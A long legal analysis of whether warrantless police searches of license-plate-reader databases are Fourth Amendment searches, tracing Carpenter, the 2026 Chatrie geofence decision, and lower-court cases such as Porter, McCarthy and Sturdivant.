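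The prosecutors obtained Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant. They used the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that let a judge order a carrier to hand over records if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe they were relevant to an investigation, a much lower standard than probable cause. One order went to MetroPCS, which produced 127 days of records. Another covered seven days of Sprint records, of which Sprint produced two. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the government obtained 12,898 location points in total, an average of 101 a day. An FBI agent used them to make maps that placed the phone near four of the robberies. A jury convicted Carpenter, and the court sentenced him to more than 100 years in prison.

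Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, began with the two *Jones* concurrences. He read them as agreement among five justices that people reasonably expect privacy "in the whole of their physical movements," even in public. The majority adopted that view as part of its own reasoning.

Roberts reasoned that phone records invade that expectation of privacy partly because of their detail. The government argued that the wedges were too large to matter, since they could not by themselves place Carpenter at a crime scene. Roberts answered that investigators could combine the location points with other information to work out where he had been, and that prosecutors had thought the data accurate enough to feature in their closing argument. He added that the Court's rule had to allow for better systems already in use or in development.

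Another reason for the ruling was that people "compulsively carry" phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Roberts compared tracking a phone to fitting its user with an ankle monitor. He contrasted phones with cars, which people regularly leave, and quoted an older opinion that a car "has little capacity for escaping public scrutiny." This part of *Carpenter* poses a difficulty for anyone challenging a plate reader, because plate readers record cars.

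The next two reasons fit plate readers much better. CSLI let police "travel back in time," because carriers kept the records for up to five years, and officers did not have to decide in advance whom to follow. The carriers also logged every phone, about 400 million devices, so the power to track "runs against everyone." Norfolk's cameras work the same way on a smaller scale, and a detective can look back only 21 days.

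Roberts also stressed how easily police could get years of movements, with "just the click of a button." Searching a license plate's past locations takes a detective about as much effort.

### What people give to a bank or a phone company

The government's main defense in *Carpenter* was the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The doctrine comes mostly from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators looking into tax evasion subpoenaed a man's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court found no search, because they were the banks' business records and Miller had taken the risk that a bank would share them. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police used a device that recorded the numbers a man dialed from his home phone. The Court again found no search, because he had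 given those numbers to the phone company to place his calls.

Carpenter's phone had also conveyed his location to a company, but Roberts refused to extend the doctrine to that information for two reasons. A complete record of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialed numbers. People also don't really choose to share that record, because a phone produces CSLI whenever it is on and is "indispensable to participation in modern society."

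Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that this drew a strange line. The government could still collect months of credit card and phone call records without conducting a search, but collecting more than six days of antenna records that placed a man within several hundred city blocks counted as one. The majority did not fully answer this objection. It said location was different and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

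### Seven days and the security camera exception

In a footnote, Roberts addressed a fallback rule under which only requests covering more than a set period would count as searches. Carpenter had proposed a limit of 24 hours, and the government had proposed seven days. Roberts declined to say whether any period was short enough to be free of the Fourth Amendment. He wrote that it was enough to hold that "accessing seven days of CSLI constitutes a Fourth Amendment search."

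The seven-day figure in Carpenter came from the order to Sprint, which asked for seven days of data and yielded two. That was the shortest request in the case, so the figure didn't reflect a finding about how much tracking it takes to reveal a person's life.

Roberts also called the decision "a narrow one." He left open live tracking of phones, "tower dumps" that list every phone connected to one cell site, and business records that happen to reveal location. He wrote that the Court was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras."

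Roberts did not define "conventional," and it is hard to say whether a plate reader qualifies. A Flock camera is a camera on a pole, and police were using plate readers long before 2018. But with a shopkeeper's camera, an officer has to find the shop and watch footage of one doorway, and cannot type in a name to get a list of every doorway a person has walked through. The exception covers Flock if "conventional" describes the hardware, but probably does not cover a searchable network of cameras if the word describes what police could traditionally learn from that hardware. Either way, Roberts only set conventional tools aside and did not hold that using them can never be a search.

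### Two hours around a credit union

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court dealt with the shorter periods that *Carpenter* had left open. In May 2019, a gunman robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of a nearby church, apparently talking on a cell phone, but the investigation stalled.

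Officers turned to Google, whose Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, using GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell sites. It could place a phone within about 20 meters and estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had switched the service on.

The police got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to turn over data on every phone inside a boundary on the map around the time of a crime. They drew a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside it during a one-hour window. The officers picked nine, and Google showed where those users had gone over two hours, both inside and outside the circle. The officers then picked three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the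 robbery.

A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, said this wasn't a search, and the full court split 7–7 when it reheard the case. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

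Kagan wrote that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied "as well or better" to Location History. The table compares her figures with the sightings of the two Norfolk plaintiffs.

| | Carpenter's CSLI | Chatrie's Location History | Norfolk plate sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average records per day | 101 | About 720 | 2 to 3 |
| What each record shows | A phone within one-eighth to four square miles | A phone within about 20 meters | A car passing one camera |
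| Movements inside buildings | By inference | Yes, sometimes by floor | No |
| How far back police could look | Up to five years | No fixed limit | 21 days |

At the moment a camera photographs a car, the plate sighting is at least as precise as a Location History point and far more precise than cell-site location information. But Carpenter's phone produced about 40 times as many records a day as the cameras produced for a Norfolk driver, and Location History produced nearly 300 times as many. A court that cares most about detail can easily distinguish the Norfolk cameras from either kind of phone record.

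### Why two hours was enough

The government's main argument in *Chatrie* was that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. It said a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. On this view, officers should be able to get a short period of location data without any Fourth Amendment limits. Kagan called this a "grace period."

She answered that records covering a short period can reveal a great deal, and repeated Sotomayor's list from *Jones* of trips that people consider private. She added that Location History let officers choose a place first and then see who had been there. With less than two hours of data, they could identify people at a gun show or a political rally.

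Kagan argued more broadly that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on the amount or quality of the information collected: "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies." In *Katz*, agents recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), officers pointed a heat sensor at a house and learned nothing intimate, but the Court still called it a search. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has also searched the house.

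Kagan thought this made even more sense when officers can pick a few hours from "an all-encompassing database." An officer who follows a suspect for two hours sees only those two hours, while an officer with access to Location History can look back over everything and choose the two hours that matter. The short time frame therefore did little to limit the government's power, and Kagan called it "more a practical benefit to the government." She was concerned that officials had access to all of a phone user's movements, in public and in private, and compared this power to a "virtual panopticon," after the prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate.

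She also thought a grace period would be unworkable. In a footnote, she asked whether a six-hour limit would let an officer get one six-hour block, skip half an hour and then get another, and whether state and federal investigators would get six hours each.

The government also argued that Chatrie had not gone home, while conceding that following someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search. Kagan replied that whether something is a search can't depend on what it finds, because an officer can't know that in advance. This is a problem for any rule that counts plate sightings after the fact, because a detective who looks up the blue pickup doesn't know beforehand whether there will be one sighting or twelve.

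### Sharing by tapping "yes"

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements. A phone produces CSLI automatically, but a user has to turn on Location History. The government estimated that only about a third of Google account holders had done so.

Kagan thought this choice was less voluntary than it looked. Google repeatedly asked users to turn the service on, and it told people with Android phones that their devices might not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell users in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the police might get the records. Kagan also doubted that Fourth Amendment protection could depend on how popular a feature was. The government had said at argument that the case would be much closer if 80 percent of users had turned the service on, and she asked how anyone could know in advance where the line was.

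Her main objection was that almost everything people do on a phone requires them to agree to something. Sending an email or uploading a photo puts private material on a company's server too. If each of these counted as giving up privacy, very little would be protected. She concluded that people do not lose their rights "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

She gave an additional reason to protect Location History, which did not apply to CSLI. Users could edit their Location History and looked at it themselves, to remember a restaurant or check how far they had walked, which made it close to a personal journal stored by Google.

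Commentators disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine survives. Law professor Matthew Tokson describes it as "on life support" in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the ruling "narrow and incremental" and says its main effect was to remove *Carpenter*'s time limit. Just Security is right about the holding, since Kagan distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* instead of overruling them. But her reasoning is hard to limit to location records. TeachPrivacy (2026) notes that bank accounts and phone numbers were indispensable to daily life in the 1970s too, and nobody has explained why that mattered so little then.

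The doctrine fits plate readers poorly because the driver of the pickup has no account with Flock and never got a prompt to accept or refuse. Police defend plate queries mainly with *Knotts*, arguing that the driver exposed the car to everyone on the road. That argument is related to the doctrine, since, as Roberts noted in *Carpenter*, the *Knotts* Court relied on *Smith* when it said that a driver had "voluntarily conveyed" his route to anyone who looked. If using a phone app no longer counts as voluntary exposure because it is an ordinary part of life, driving to work might not either. Tokson thinks the new approach would likely protect people who walk on sidewalks where facial recognition cameras constantly monitor them, and a driver passing plate readers is in much the same position.

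No court has to extend Kagan's reasoning to Flock's records. Kagan was writing about information that a user gives to a company and expects it to keep private. Drivers display their plates to strangers, as the law requires, and cannot consult or edit Flock's log of their trips, so the journal argument doesn't help them. They would have to rely on *Carpenter*, which protected CSLI even though most phone users don't know it exists.

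### Gorsuch's property route

Gorsuch thinks that the *Katz* test has no basis in the Constitution and that nobody knows how to apply it. He asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade a reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer following someone for the same time would not. He would ask instead whether the government searched something that belonged to Chatrie.

Gorsuch concluded that it had. The Fourth Amendment protects "effects," which in the 18th century meant personal property, and he thought the Location History data qualified. Google's terms called it the user's information. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to keep others out. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Leaving the data on Google's servers did not change who owned it, any more than handing car keys to a valet gives away the car.

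This approach does not help most drivers. The owner of the pickup has no contract with Flock and no right to delete a sighting. A lawyer might argue that the camera searches the truck, since the truck is certainly an effect under the Fourth Amendment and Gorsuch defined a search as looking something over to find something. But Gorsuch did not say that looking at the outside of someone's property from a public road is a search, and his question about the officer following a suspect suggests that he would not call it one.

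### Alito and Barrett in dissent

Justice Alito spent much of his dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the question. He wrote that Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway because the officers had relied on a warrant in good faith. Google had also moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025, so it could no longer answer geofence warrants. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the ruling probably won't help Chatrie but points out that many other apps, such as the Starbucks app, still collect location data.

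Alito thought the search question was easy under older law. In his view, Chatrie had let Google use his location for its own business, as Miller had let his bank use his financial information, and Chatrie didn't own the facts about where he had been. Alito wrote that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could still ask the proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. By the same argument, the pickup's owner wouldn't own the fact that it passed a camera on Elm Street.

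Alito also thought that *Carpenter* did not require a warrant here. He reasoned that two hours of tracking was very different from 127 days, that the circle was centered on a public place, and that users did not need Location History. He quoted his 2012 *Jones* concurrence, which distinguished brief from extended tracking and had helped create new protection for people under long surveillance. In 2026 he used that distinction to argue, unsuccessfully, that short surveillance should have no such protection.

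Alito warned that the majority's rule had no limit. He said all that now mattered was whether police could easily get location information with technology that had not existed in "an earlier age." If he were right, a historical plate query would plainly need a warrant. But no other justice joined that passage. Thomas joined only the part about whether the Court should have taken the case, and Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts on earlier law and on why *Carpenter* didn't apply. A dissenter's account is also weak evidence of what the majority meant, because dissenters have a reason to make the majority's rule sound extreme.

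Barrett wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*, but she thought Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy in records of his "public movements" that he had chosen to give Google. Drivers may not have chosen to give Flock anything, but its cameras do record their public movements. If Gorsuch and the three dissenters are all unlikely to side with a driver, a challenge to plate readers would need every member of Kagan's majority.

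### Both sides claim the ruling

The drivers' lawyers focus on the database. At a July briefing covered by The Record, Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice said that the Court had looked at "the capabilities of the technology overall" and not only at how officers had used it. He also said that the justices were worried about retrospective and indiscriminate surveillance, which is true of plate readers too.

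That is a fair account of Kagan's reasoning, and it would change how a court looks at a query. The police could no longer defend a search for the pickup by saying it covered a single Tuesday, because the detective would have chosen that Tuesday from a database that covered the past three weeks. Flock's software can also work much like a geofence, since an officer can call up every car that passed a camera in a given hour. If the camera were beside a mosque, that search would show who drove up for Friday prayers, which is close to what Kagan feared about rallies and gun shows.

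But that argument is incomplete, because Kagan wrote that the amount of information doesn't matter *where the Fourth Amendment applies*, which leaves open whether it applies to sightings of a car. In her examples, the government said it had taken only a little from something already protected, such as a home or a private call. The Court had held in *Carpenter* that phone location is protected too, but a driver still has to persuade a judge that plate histories are.

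Goldsticker (2026), Flock's vice president for litigation, argues in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology* that the opinion shows why a judge should refuse. Goldsticker relies on two phrases in particular. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the surveillance there was "confined to public roads," a fact she called crucial to that decision. She also wrote in a footnote that the circle around the credit union did not turn Location History into a "public-movements-only technology." Flock's cameras record only vehicles in public view, and only at the cameras' locations. Goldsticker reads the opinion as reaffirming the distinction that has protected plate readers in court.

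Other parts of her opinion support this. She wrote that obtaining Location History had to be a search because the data could show someone inside a home, where the Court had held in *Karo* that even monitoring a beeper was a search. A plate reader on a public road can't show someone inside a home. *Chatrie* also did not withdraw what Roberts had written about security cameras, and no justice objected to the Midlothian police's use of security footage.

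Goldsticker claims too much. Kagan brought up public roads to explain why *Knotts* did not help the government, and she did not say that everything on a public road is open to the police. In the paragraph before, she described *Jones* as a case in which five justices found a search "notwithstanding *Knotts*." She also wrote that this had made sense to the *Carpenter* Court "even though the movements occurred in public." If tracking the Jeep in *Jones* on public streets for four weeks can be a search, then a search cannot require entry into private places. In the footnote, she was answering Alito's point that the circle surrounded a public place. She never said how she would treat a technology that recorded only public movements.

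Soyfer's reading also has a weakness, because the power that alarmed Kagan was access to *all* of a person's movements. Two or three sightings a day capture a small part of anyone's driving and nothing the driver does on foot. A court that weighs the capabilities of a plate database also has to consider its limits.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told The Record that courts should not consider plate readers alone, because they are "just the connecting point" to police systems that also hold social media activity, drone video and footage from thousands of other cameras. He thinks *Chatrie* "certainly strengthens" the case against collecting plate data without a warrant. *Carpenter* also gives his argument some support, because Roberts took into account what investigators could work out by combining coarse phone records with other information. But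 a defendant would have to prove what the department's systems could actually connect, and many small departments may have little beyond the plate log.

Flock's statements about *Chatrie* don't quite match. A company spokesperson told The Record that the decision was not relevant to Flock, while Goldsticker wrote that it was relevant because it strengthened Flock's position. He also cited the company's audit logs, access controls and retention limits as the kind of safeguards that the ruling supports. Kagan did not discuss such measures, and in *Carpenter* Roberts rejected a similar argument from Kennedy, who had stressed that a judge approved the orders for Carpenter's records. Roberts replied that this confused whether a search had happened with whether it was reasonable. Unlike an audit log, a short retention period reduces what a query can reveal, so it may affect whether the query counts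 as a search.

Plate readers share some features with the technology in each of the cases that both sides cite, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on their combination of features. The tracker on Jones's Jeep recorded public movements almost continuously, but it tracked only one suspect, whom agents had to choose first. Location History covered hundreds of millions of people and reached back in time, but it also tracked them indoors. A plate database reaches back in time too, and it records cars whether or not their drivers are suspects, but it covers only roads and has many gaps.

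### Where would a threshold go?

The mosaic theory requires a court to say how many sightings are too many. Kagan rejected that kind of line for phones and protected even the first two hours, relying on questions about resetting the clock and about parallel state and federal investigations. Kerr raised nearly the same questions in 2012, but as a reason not to adopt the mosaic theory.

A judge could avoid the conflict by limiting *Chatrie* to phones, which is all that its holding covers. Cars would stay under *Knotts* and the *Jones* concurrences, and a plate query would become a search only when it returned too much information. A trial judge could easily defend this cautious approach. But it would require the judge to draw the kind of line that five justices had just called unworkable, and a detective would not know whether a query was a search until after reading the results.

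A judge could instead apply *Chatrie* in full and treat every historical plate query as a search. Tokson's view of the ruling points in this direction. He thinks courts can reasonably ignore duration when surveillance is retrospective, because everyone's past is then open to inspection. A plate database is retrospective. But he doesn't want courts to ignore duration everywhere. He writes that a police officer may photograph a house from the sidewalk, but a hidden camera that watches the same house for months is different, and a court that ignored duration would have trouble explaining why. Treating every query as a search, like the all-or-nothing rule Kerr described, would require a warrant even to check one corner at noon, although *Knotts* is still good law.

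A judge could also take a middle course, which the Court has not adopted, by keeping the threshold but applying it to the database instead of the query. The judge would ask whether a city's cameras are dense enough, and their records kept long enough, to reconstruct most of what its drivers do. If so, every historical query would be a search, even for one afternoon, and if not, none would be. This fits Kagan's concern with what officials are able to see. It also meets her demand that police know beforehand whether they are conducting a search, since a department can count its cameras before anyone types in a plate.

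Lawyers would still argue over how many cameras make a network all-encompassing, and whether to count those of neighboring cities that share their data. But a judge would consider how many cameras the pickup could have passed in those 18 days, and how much of its driving they could have recorded, instead of relying on the twelve sightings.

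## Why have most courts allowed warrantless plate searches?

Defendants who challenge plate-reader evidence nearly always lose. Just after the Oklahoma ruling in October 2026, Jacob Sullum of Reason still wrote that courts had sided with the police "almost uniformly." The table lists nine criminal cases and, where later opinions and briefs report it, the number of sightings police obtained.

| Case | Court | Date | Sightings police obtained | Period | Result |
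|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth v. McCarthy | Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court | April 2020 | Every crossing of two bridges, with trips onto Cape Cod on 48 days | 74 days | No search |
| United States v. Bowers | Federal trial court, W.D. Pennsylvania | October 2021 | 106, at 33 locations | 4.5 months | No search |
| United States v. Mapson | Eleventh Circuit | 2024 | Sightings at three locations | — | Defendant lost, apparently without a ruling on the search question |
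| United States v. Martin | Federal trial court, E.D. Virginia | 2024 | One query with 2,500 results, the system's maximum | — | No search |
| United States v. Sturdivant | Federal trial court, N.D. Ohio | June 2025 | At least 26 | 6 weeks | No search; on appeal |
| United States v. Slaybaugh | Federal trial court, M.D. Alabama | July 2025 | 72 | 21 days | No search; appealed |
| Commonwealth v. Church | Virginia Court of Appeals | October 2025 | — | — | Prosecution won |
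| State v. Simonson | Washington state court | — | — | — | Prosecution won |
| United States v. Porter | Fifth Circuit | March 2026 | One alert, plus hits earlier that day and the day before | 2 days | No search; Supreme Court petition filed |

In February 2026, the State of Georgia (2026) and 15 other states filed a brief supporting the government in *Slaybaugh*. They listed 26 federal rulings for the police, citing all of them as rejecting an argument based on *Carpenter*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018. The total is slightly inflated because it counts one Florida lawsuit twice and includes both the *Slaybaugh* ruling under appeal and a Montana case from 2015, before *Carpenter*. Without those three entries, 23 rulings remain, all in favor of the police.

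However, all of them came from trial judges, whose rulings do not bind other judges. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio wrote that no federal appeals court had decided the question in a criminal case since *Carpenter*. An appeals court had decided *Mapson* the year before, but Calabrese was probably right that it left the question open, because the 16 states did not cite *Mapson* even when writing to that same court.

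Trial judges have not been unanimous either. In *Church*, Ronnie Church won in the trial court and the prosecution appealed. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), which EFF filed jointly with the ACLU and a national association of defense lawyers, supported him on appeal, but the Virginia Court of Appeals ruled for the prosecution.

### One alert in Gautier

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, appears to have been the first federal appeals court to fill the gap that Calabrese described. Its case began in January 2024 in Gautier, Mississippi, when Officer Charles Hoggard got a phone alert that a camera had just read the plate of a car linked to a crime. A dispatcher told him that the car was associated with Elijah Porter, who had an outstanding arrest warrant for aggravated assault. Hoggard stopped the car and later testified that he saw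 a pistol sticking out from under the driver's seat, fitted with a switch that makes a Glock fire automatically. After a trial without a jury, a judge found Porter guilty of possessing a machine gun.

Judge Jerry Smith, writing for the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Porter* (2026), began with the rule from *Knotts* that drivers cannot expect privacy in their movements on public roads. He also cited a 1999 Fifth Circuit precedent holding that motorists have no privacy interest in their plate numbers. Gautier had no more than ten cameras, and each recorded a car only as it passed. Smith considered this much closer to the beeper in *Knotts* than to the phone records in *Carpenter*, because the cameras could not follow anyone off the road.

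Smith also relied on Hoggard's testimony. The cameras had spotted Porter's car earlier that day and the day before, but Hoggard had failed to find it in heavy traffic. Smith took this as evidence of how limited the system was.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. A detective who wants to know where a car has been can use an hour-old sighting as well as a fresh one, even if the older sighting may be useless to an officer trying to catch the driver. Smith acknowledged that the system kept a history that police could search without having chosen a suspect in advance, but he thought ten cameras recorded too little for this to matter.

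*Porter* is also mainly about a hot-list alert. Police already had grounds to arrest Porter, and Hoggard learned from the camera roughly where to find him. Smith's wording is broad enough to cover a historical query, and trial judges in the Fifth Circuit will probably apply it to one. But the only earlier sightings he described were from two days, and he tied his conclusion to the technology "in the instant case" and its ten locations. A defendant tracked through hundreds of cameras could reasonably argue that Smith did not decide a case like theirs.

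### Two bridges to Cape Cod

Six years earlier, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had gone much further toward protecting drivers in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), although it ruled against the driver. Police in Barnstable suspected Jason McCarthy of supplying heroin to a dealer on Cape Cod. Four state police cameras on the Bourne and Sagamore bridges recorded nearly every car driving onto or off the Cape.

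On February 1, 2017, officers put McCarthy's black Hyundai on a hot list. They also made a spreadsheet of all the car's bridge crossings since December 1, which showed trips onto the Cape on 48 days, sometimes more than once a day. After an alert on February 22, officers followed the Hyundai to a quiet residential road. They watched McCarthy meet the dealer for about 30 seconds, stopped both cars, and found heroin on the dealer.

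Justice Frank Gaziano, writing for the court, accepted the mosaic theory. He agreed with the prosecution that a single plate reader resembles an officer in a parked cruiser watching traffic. But an officer can't work around the clock, record nearly every passing plate and its location, and keep the records for at least a year. He wrote that "with enough cameras in enough locations," historical plate data would amount to a search. He considered the state's one-year retention period long enough to raise the problem.

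Gaziano also thought the placement of the cameras mattered as much as their number. Cameras near homes or places of worship, or along residential side streets, reveal more than cameras on highways. He treated driving as an indispensable part of modern life, as Roberts had treated carrying a phone. He warned that if a network were dense enough, even hot-list alerts could count as searches, although police could still use them without a warrant in an emergency, such as when a child is missing.

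McCarthy lost because the four cameras were placed where they could show when he reached the Cape and when he left, but not where he went in between. Gaziano compared the cameras to a phone network with only two towers.

The comparison is fair, but the spreadsheet still revealed a habit. Police thought McCarthy was making regular deliveries, and the pattern of his crossings supported that belief. In *Maynard*, Judge Ginsburg worried about this kind of inference from repeated trips. The Massachusetts court instead asked whether police had a substantial picture of McCarthy's movements as a whole. Under that approach, police can learn one important fact about a driver from a few well-placed cameras without it counting as a search.

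The court also had little evidence about the rest of the network. An expert witness mentioned cameras "all over the [S]tate," but nobody had established their number, their locations or how many had recorded the Hyundai. Outside groups told the court that Massachusetts had 168 in 2015, but no judge had tested that figure at a hearing. Gaziano declined to say how many cameras would be enough. McCarthy might have lost even with a fuller record, but the court could consider only the cameras on the two bridges.

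### A black Camaro in Cleveland

Calabrese had a much fuller record in *Sturdivant*, and he called the question "close and difficult." Over three weeks in December 2021, a man robbed or tried to rob ten stores around Cleveland. Surveillance video showed a black Chevrolet Camaro with a temporary plate and a bumper sticker, but investigators couldn't read the plate.

A specialist at the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives searched the Flock and ELSAG databases for cars matching the description. A Flock camera had photographed a matching Camaro about three hours after two of the robberies and within a 15-minute drive of them. This time the plate was legible, and it led to Lawrence Sturdivant, who was on parole for aggravated robbery. Agents eventually had at least 26 plate-reader photographs of his car and put 22 of them in a 131-slide timeline of the investigation.

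Calabrese relied mainly on the legal requirement that drivers display their plates. In *New York v. Class* (1986), the Supreme Court held that drivers cannot expect privacy in the identification number on a car's dashboard, which must be visible from outside. In *United States v. Ellison* (2006), the Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Ohio, extended that reasoning to plates. An officer had typed a plate number into a police database and learned that the car's owner was wanted for a felony. The court held that this was not a search, and Calabrese considered a plate-reader query "at most, only a marginal extension" of that ruling.

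Searching a car's past locations seems a larger step than the database check in *Ellison*, which told the officer who owned the car but not where it had been. Display laws make drivers show a number so that other people can identify their vehicles, but they don't make drivers report their trips. A driver can concede that the plate is public and still object to a three-week list of the places where cameras recorded it.

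The comparison with *Ellison* fits Sturdivant's facts better than it would fit many other cases, because the specialist first used Flock to identify a car that other cameras had already linked to the robberies. Compiling six weeks of sightings is harder to describe as identification.

Calabrese also thought *Carpenter* did not apply because the photographs were separate points with long gaps between them, and agents could not reconstruct the Camaro's routes from them. Sturdivant argued that the data had revealed his girlfriend's address and the nights he spent there. But no camera had caught the car before 6:30 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m., and no photograph linked it to a particular home. Agents appeared to have found the girlfriend by ordinary detective work.

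Even so, Calabrese conceded several points to the defense. He wrote that plate databases are not strictly a conventional tool, that each sighting can be more precise than a cell-site record, and that the driver is usually the registered owner or a friend or relative. He thought agents probably had enough evidence and time to get a warrant, and that getting one would have been the best practice. He called the surveillance a "qualitative leap forward" from most earlier cases and warned that evidence gathered this way without a warrant was at risk.

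### What should a court count?

Judges often compare the number of sightings in a case with Carpenter's 101 location points a day. That comparison strongly favors the police. Sturdivant's 26 photographs average about 0.6 a day, Bowers's 106 about 0.8, and Slaybaugh's 72 about 3.4.

The legal basis for counting only what police obtained is *Karo*'s statement that potential invasions of privacy are not searches. Calabrese, the 16 states and even the Massachusetts court quoted it. But once a detective runs a query, the invasion is no longer potential, and a court still has to decide how to measure it.

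*Sturdivant* also shows a practical problem with counting results, because nobody knows how many there were. The specialist appears to have run 80 to 90 Flock searches between December 24 and 26, and investigators saved no reports of the results. If each search had returned the maximum of 2,500 images that the judge in *Martin* described, the total would have been at least 200,000. Nearly all would have shown other people's cars, and Sturdivant generally could not assert those drivers' rights. But the searches may also have returned more than 26 pictures of his Camaro, and if courts count only saved photographs, investigators have a reason not to save them.

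The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said that judges should count all the data that the government "collects or to which it gains access," not only the data that prosecutors use at trial. Those two amounts can be very different, because a state may collect a year of sightings from every camera while an officer gains access to one afternoon from four of them. Gaziano wrote that the court would ideally consider every stored record of the Hyundai up to McCarthy's arrest, which suggests counting everything the state collected, but those records were not in evidence.

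Chief Justice Ralph Gants wrote in a separate opinion that it matters whether police searched four cameras or a thousand, and one day or a hundred. He would require officers to preserve every query about a targeted person unless a judge approved the search beforehand. With or without that approval, they would have to keep all the results and give them to the defense on request.

Gants also suggested that the court might eventually set two thresholds. Police would need reasonable suspicion and a court order for a moderately revealing history, and probable cause and a warrant for a very revealing one. If officers got the lesser order and a judge later decided they had needed a warrant, they could keep the evidence if their original affidavit had shown probable cause. That would give cautious officers some protection while the line remained unclear, but judges would have to define two thresholds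 instead of one.

Measuring the database instead of the results would avoid these problems, but camera counts can also mislead. Calabrese put the number of cameras in the Cleveland area at roughly 1,800 to 3,000, but the saved record had only 26 pictures of one car in six weeks. Unless the unsaved results included many more, a large camera network does not always produce a detailed record of a car's movements. A defense lawyer who wants to show what a system can reveal would do better to ask for every stored sighting of the client's car than to rely on the number of cameras.

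### Sixteen states argue for the police

The brief in *Slaybaugh* is a good guide to the other standard arguments, and it was addressed to an appeals court that could bind judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Police had obtained 72 sightings of Robert Slaybaugh's vehicle over 21 days. The State of Georgia and its allies asked the Eleventh Circuit not to become the first federal court to hold that plate readers on public roads violate the Fourth Amendment. (A federal judge in Oklahoma has since ruled against a Flock search, the first in the country to do so according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).)

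The states emphasize that a car is not a person. They cite Roberts's contrast between cars and phones, and say a plate log shows only when, where and in which direction a vehicle was driving. This does limit what police can learn, but it can't be a complete answer, because the tracker in *Jones* followed a vehicle too. The states reply that the concurring justices in that case were describing a device that recorded every movement. That is true, but the argument depends on gaps in the plate record, so it gets weaker as cities add cameras.

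Their argument about security cameras is stronger. Ordinary cameras also film everyone who passes, and police can go back through the footage. The states say that if those features were enough to make plate readers unconstitutional, *Carpenter* would have called into question the same tools that Roberts said he was leaving alone. The Eleventh Circuit had also ruled for the police in *United States v. Gregory* (2025), a pole-camera case, reasoning that officers could have stationed agents there around the clock. A ruling from that court probably matters more to Slaybaugh's appeal than all 26 trial rulings on the states' list.

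Still, stationing an agent at one pole is much easier than reproducing a plate-reader network. Police would have to post someone at every camera location in the county, record every plate day and night, and sort the notes by vehicle in case a detective later asked about one. No department has ever had the staff for that. Alito's concurrence in *Jones* relied on this kind of practical limit, and *Gregory* does not answer that point.

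The states also say that the contents of the 72 sightings matter more than their number, and that none revealed anything private about Slaybaugh's family, religion or politics. He had argued only that the sightings *could* show where he lived, worked or often went, which weakens his case under *Karo*.

The last part of the brief concerns democracy and public safety. At least 22 states and the District of Columbia have statutes or rules on plate readers, and the states say that a constitutional ruling would cut this lawmaking short. Georgia's law punishes misuse but lets agencies keep data for 30 months, more than 40 times Norfolk's 21 days. The states describe eight investigations in which the cameras helped, including the rescue of a missing child and the arrest of a murder suspect. At least five of the eight involved alerts, so these cases are good evidence that alerts are valuable but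 show little about what police would lose if they needed a warrant for historical queries.

Slaybaugh's appeal was pending when the states filed their brief on February 27, 2026. In early November, R Street still described the Oklahoma ruling as the first of its kind, which suggests that Slaybaugh had not won by then.

### Rulings older than Chatrie

*McCarthy*, *Bowers*, *Mapson*, *Martin*, *Sturdivant*, *Church*, *Porter* and the trial ruling against Slaybaugh all came before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* on June 29, 2026. *Chatrie* overruled none of them, but some of their reasoning is now harder to defend.

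*Chatrie* most weakened the argument that police obtained only a few sightings. Kagan rejected that argument for phone data, no matter how short the period or how little the data revealed. Calabrese's discussion of *Carpenter* relied heavily on how few photographs there were and how little they revealed. His argument from *Ellison* is less affected, because nothing in *Chatrie* gives drivers a privacy interest in the plate itself.

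*Chatrie* also undercut two points in the states' February brief. The first relied on the footnote in *Carpenter* that left room for warrantless access to a short period of phone records. The second relied on an Eleventh Circuit opinion suggesting that a geofence around six public places was not a search. The states still have the part of their argument that is specific to cars, plates and cameras on public roads.

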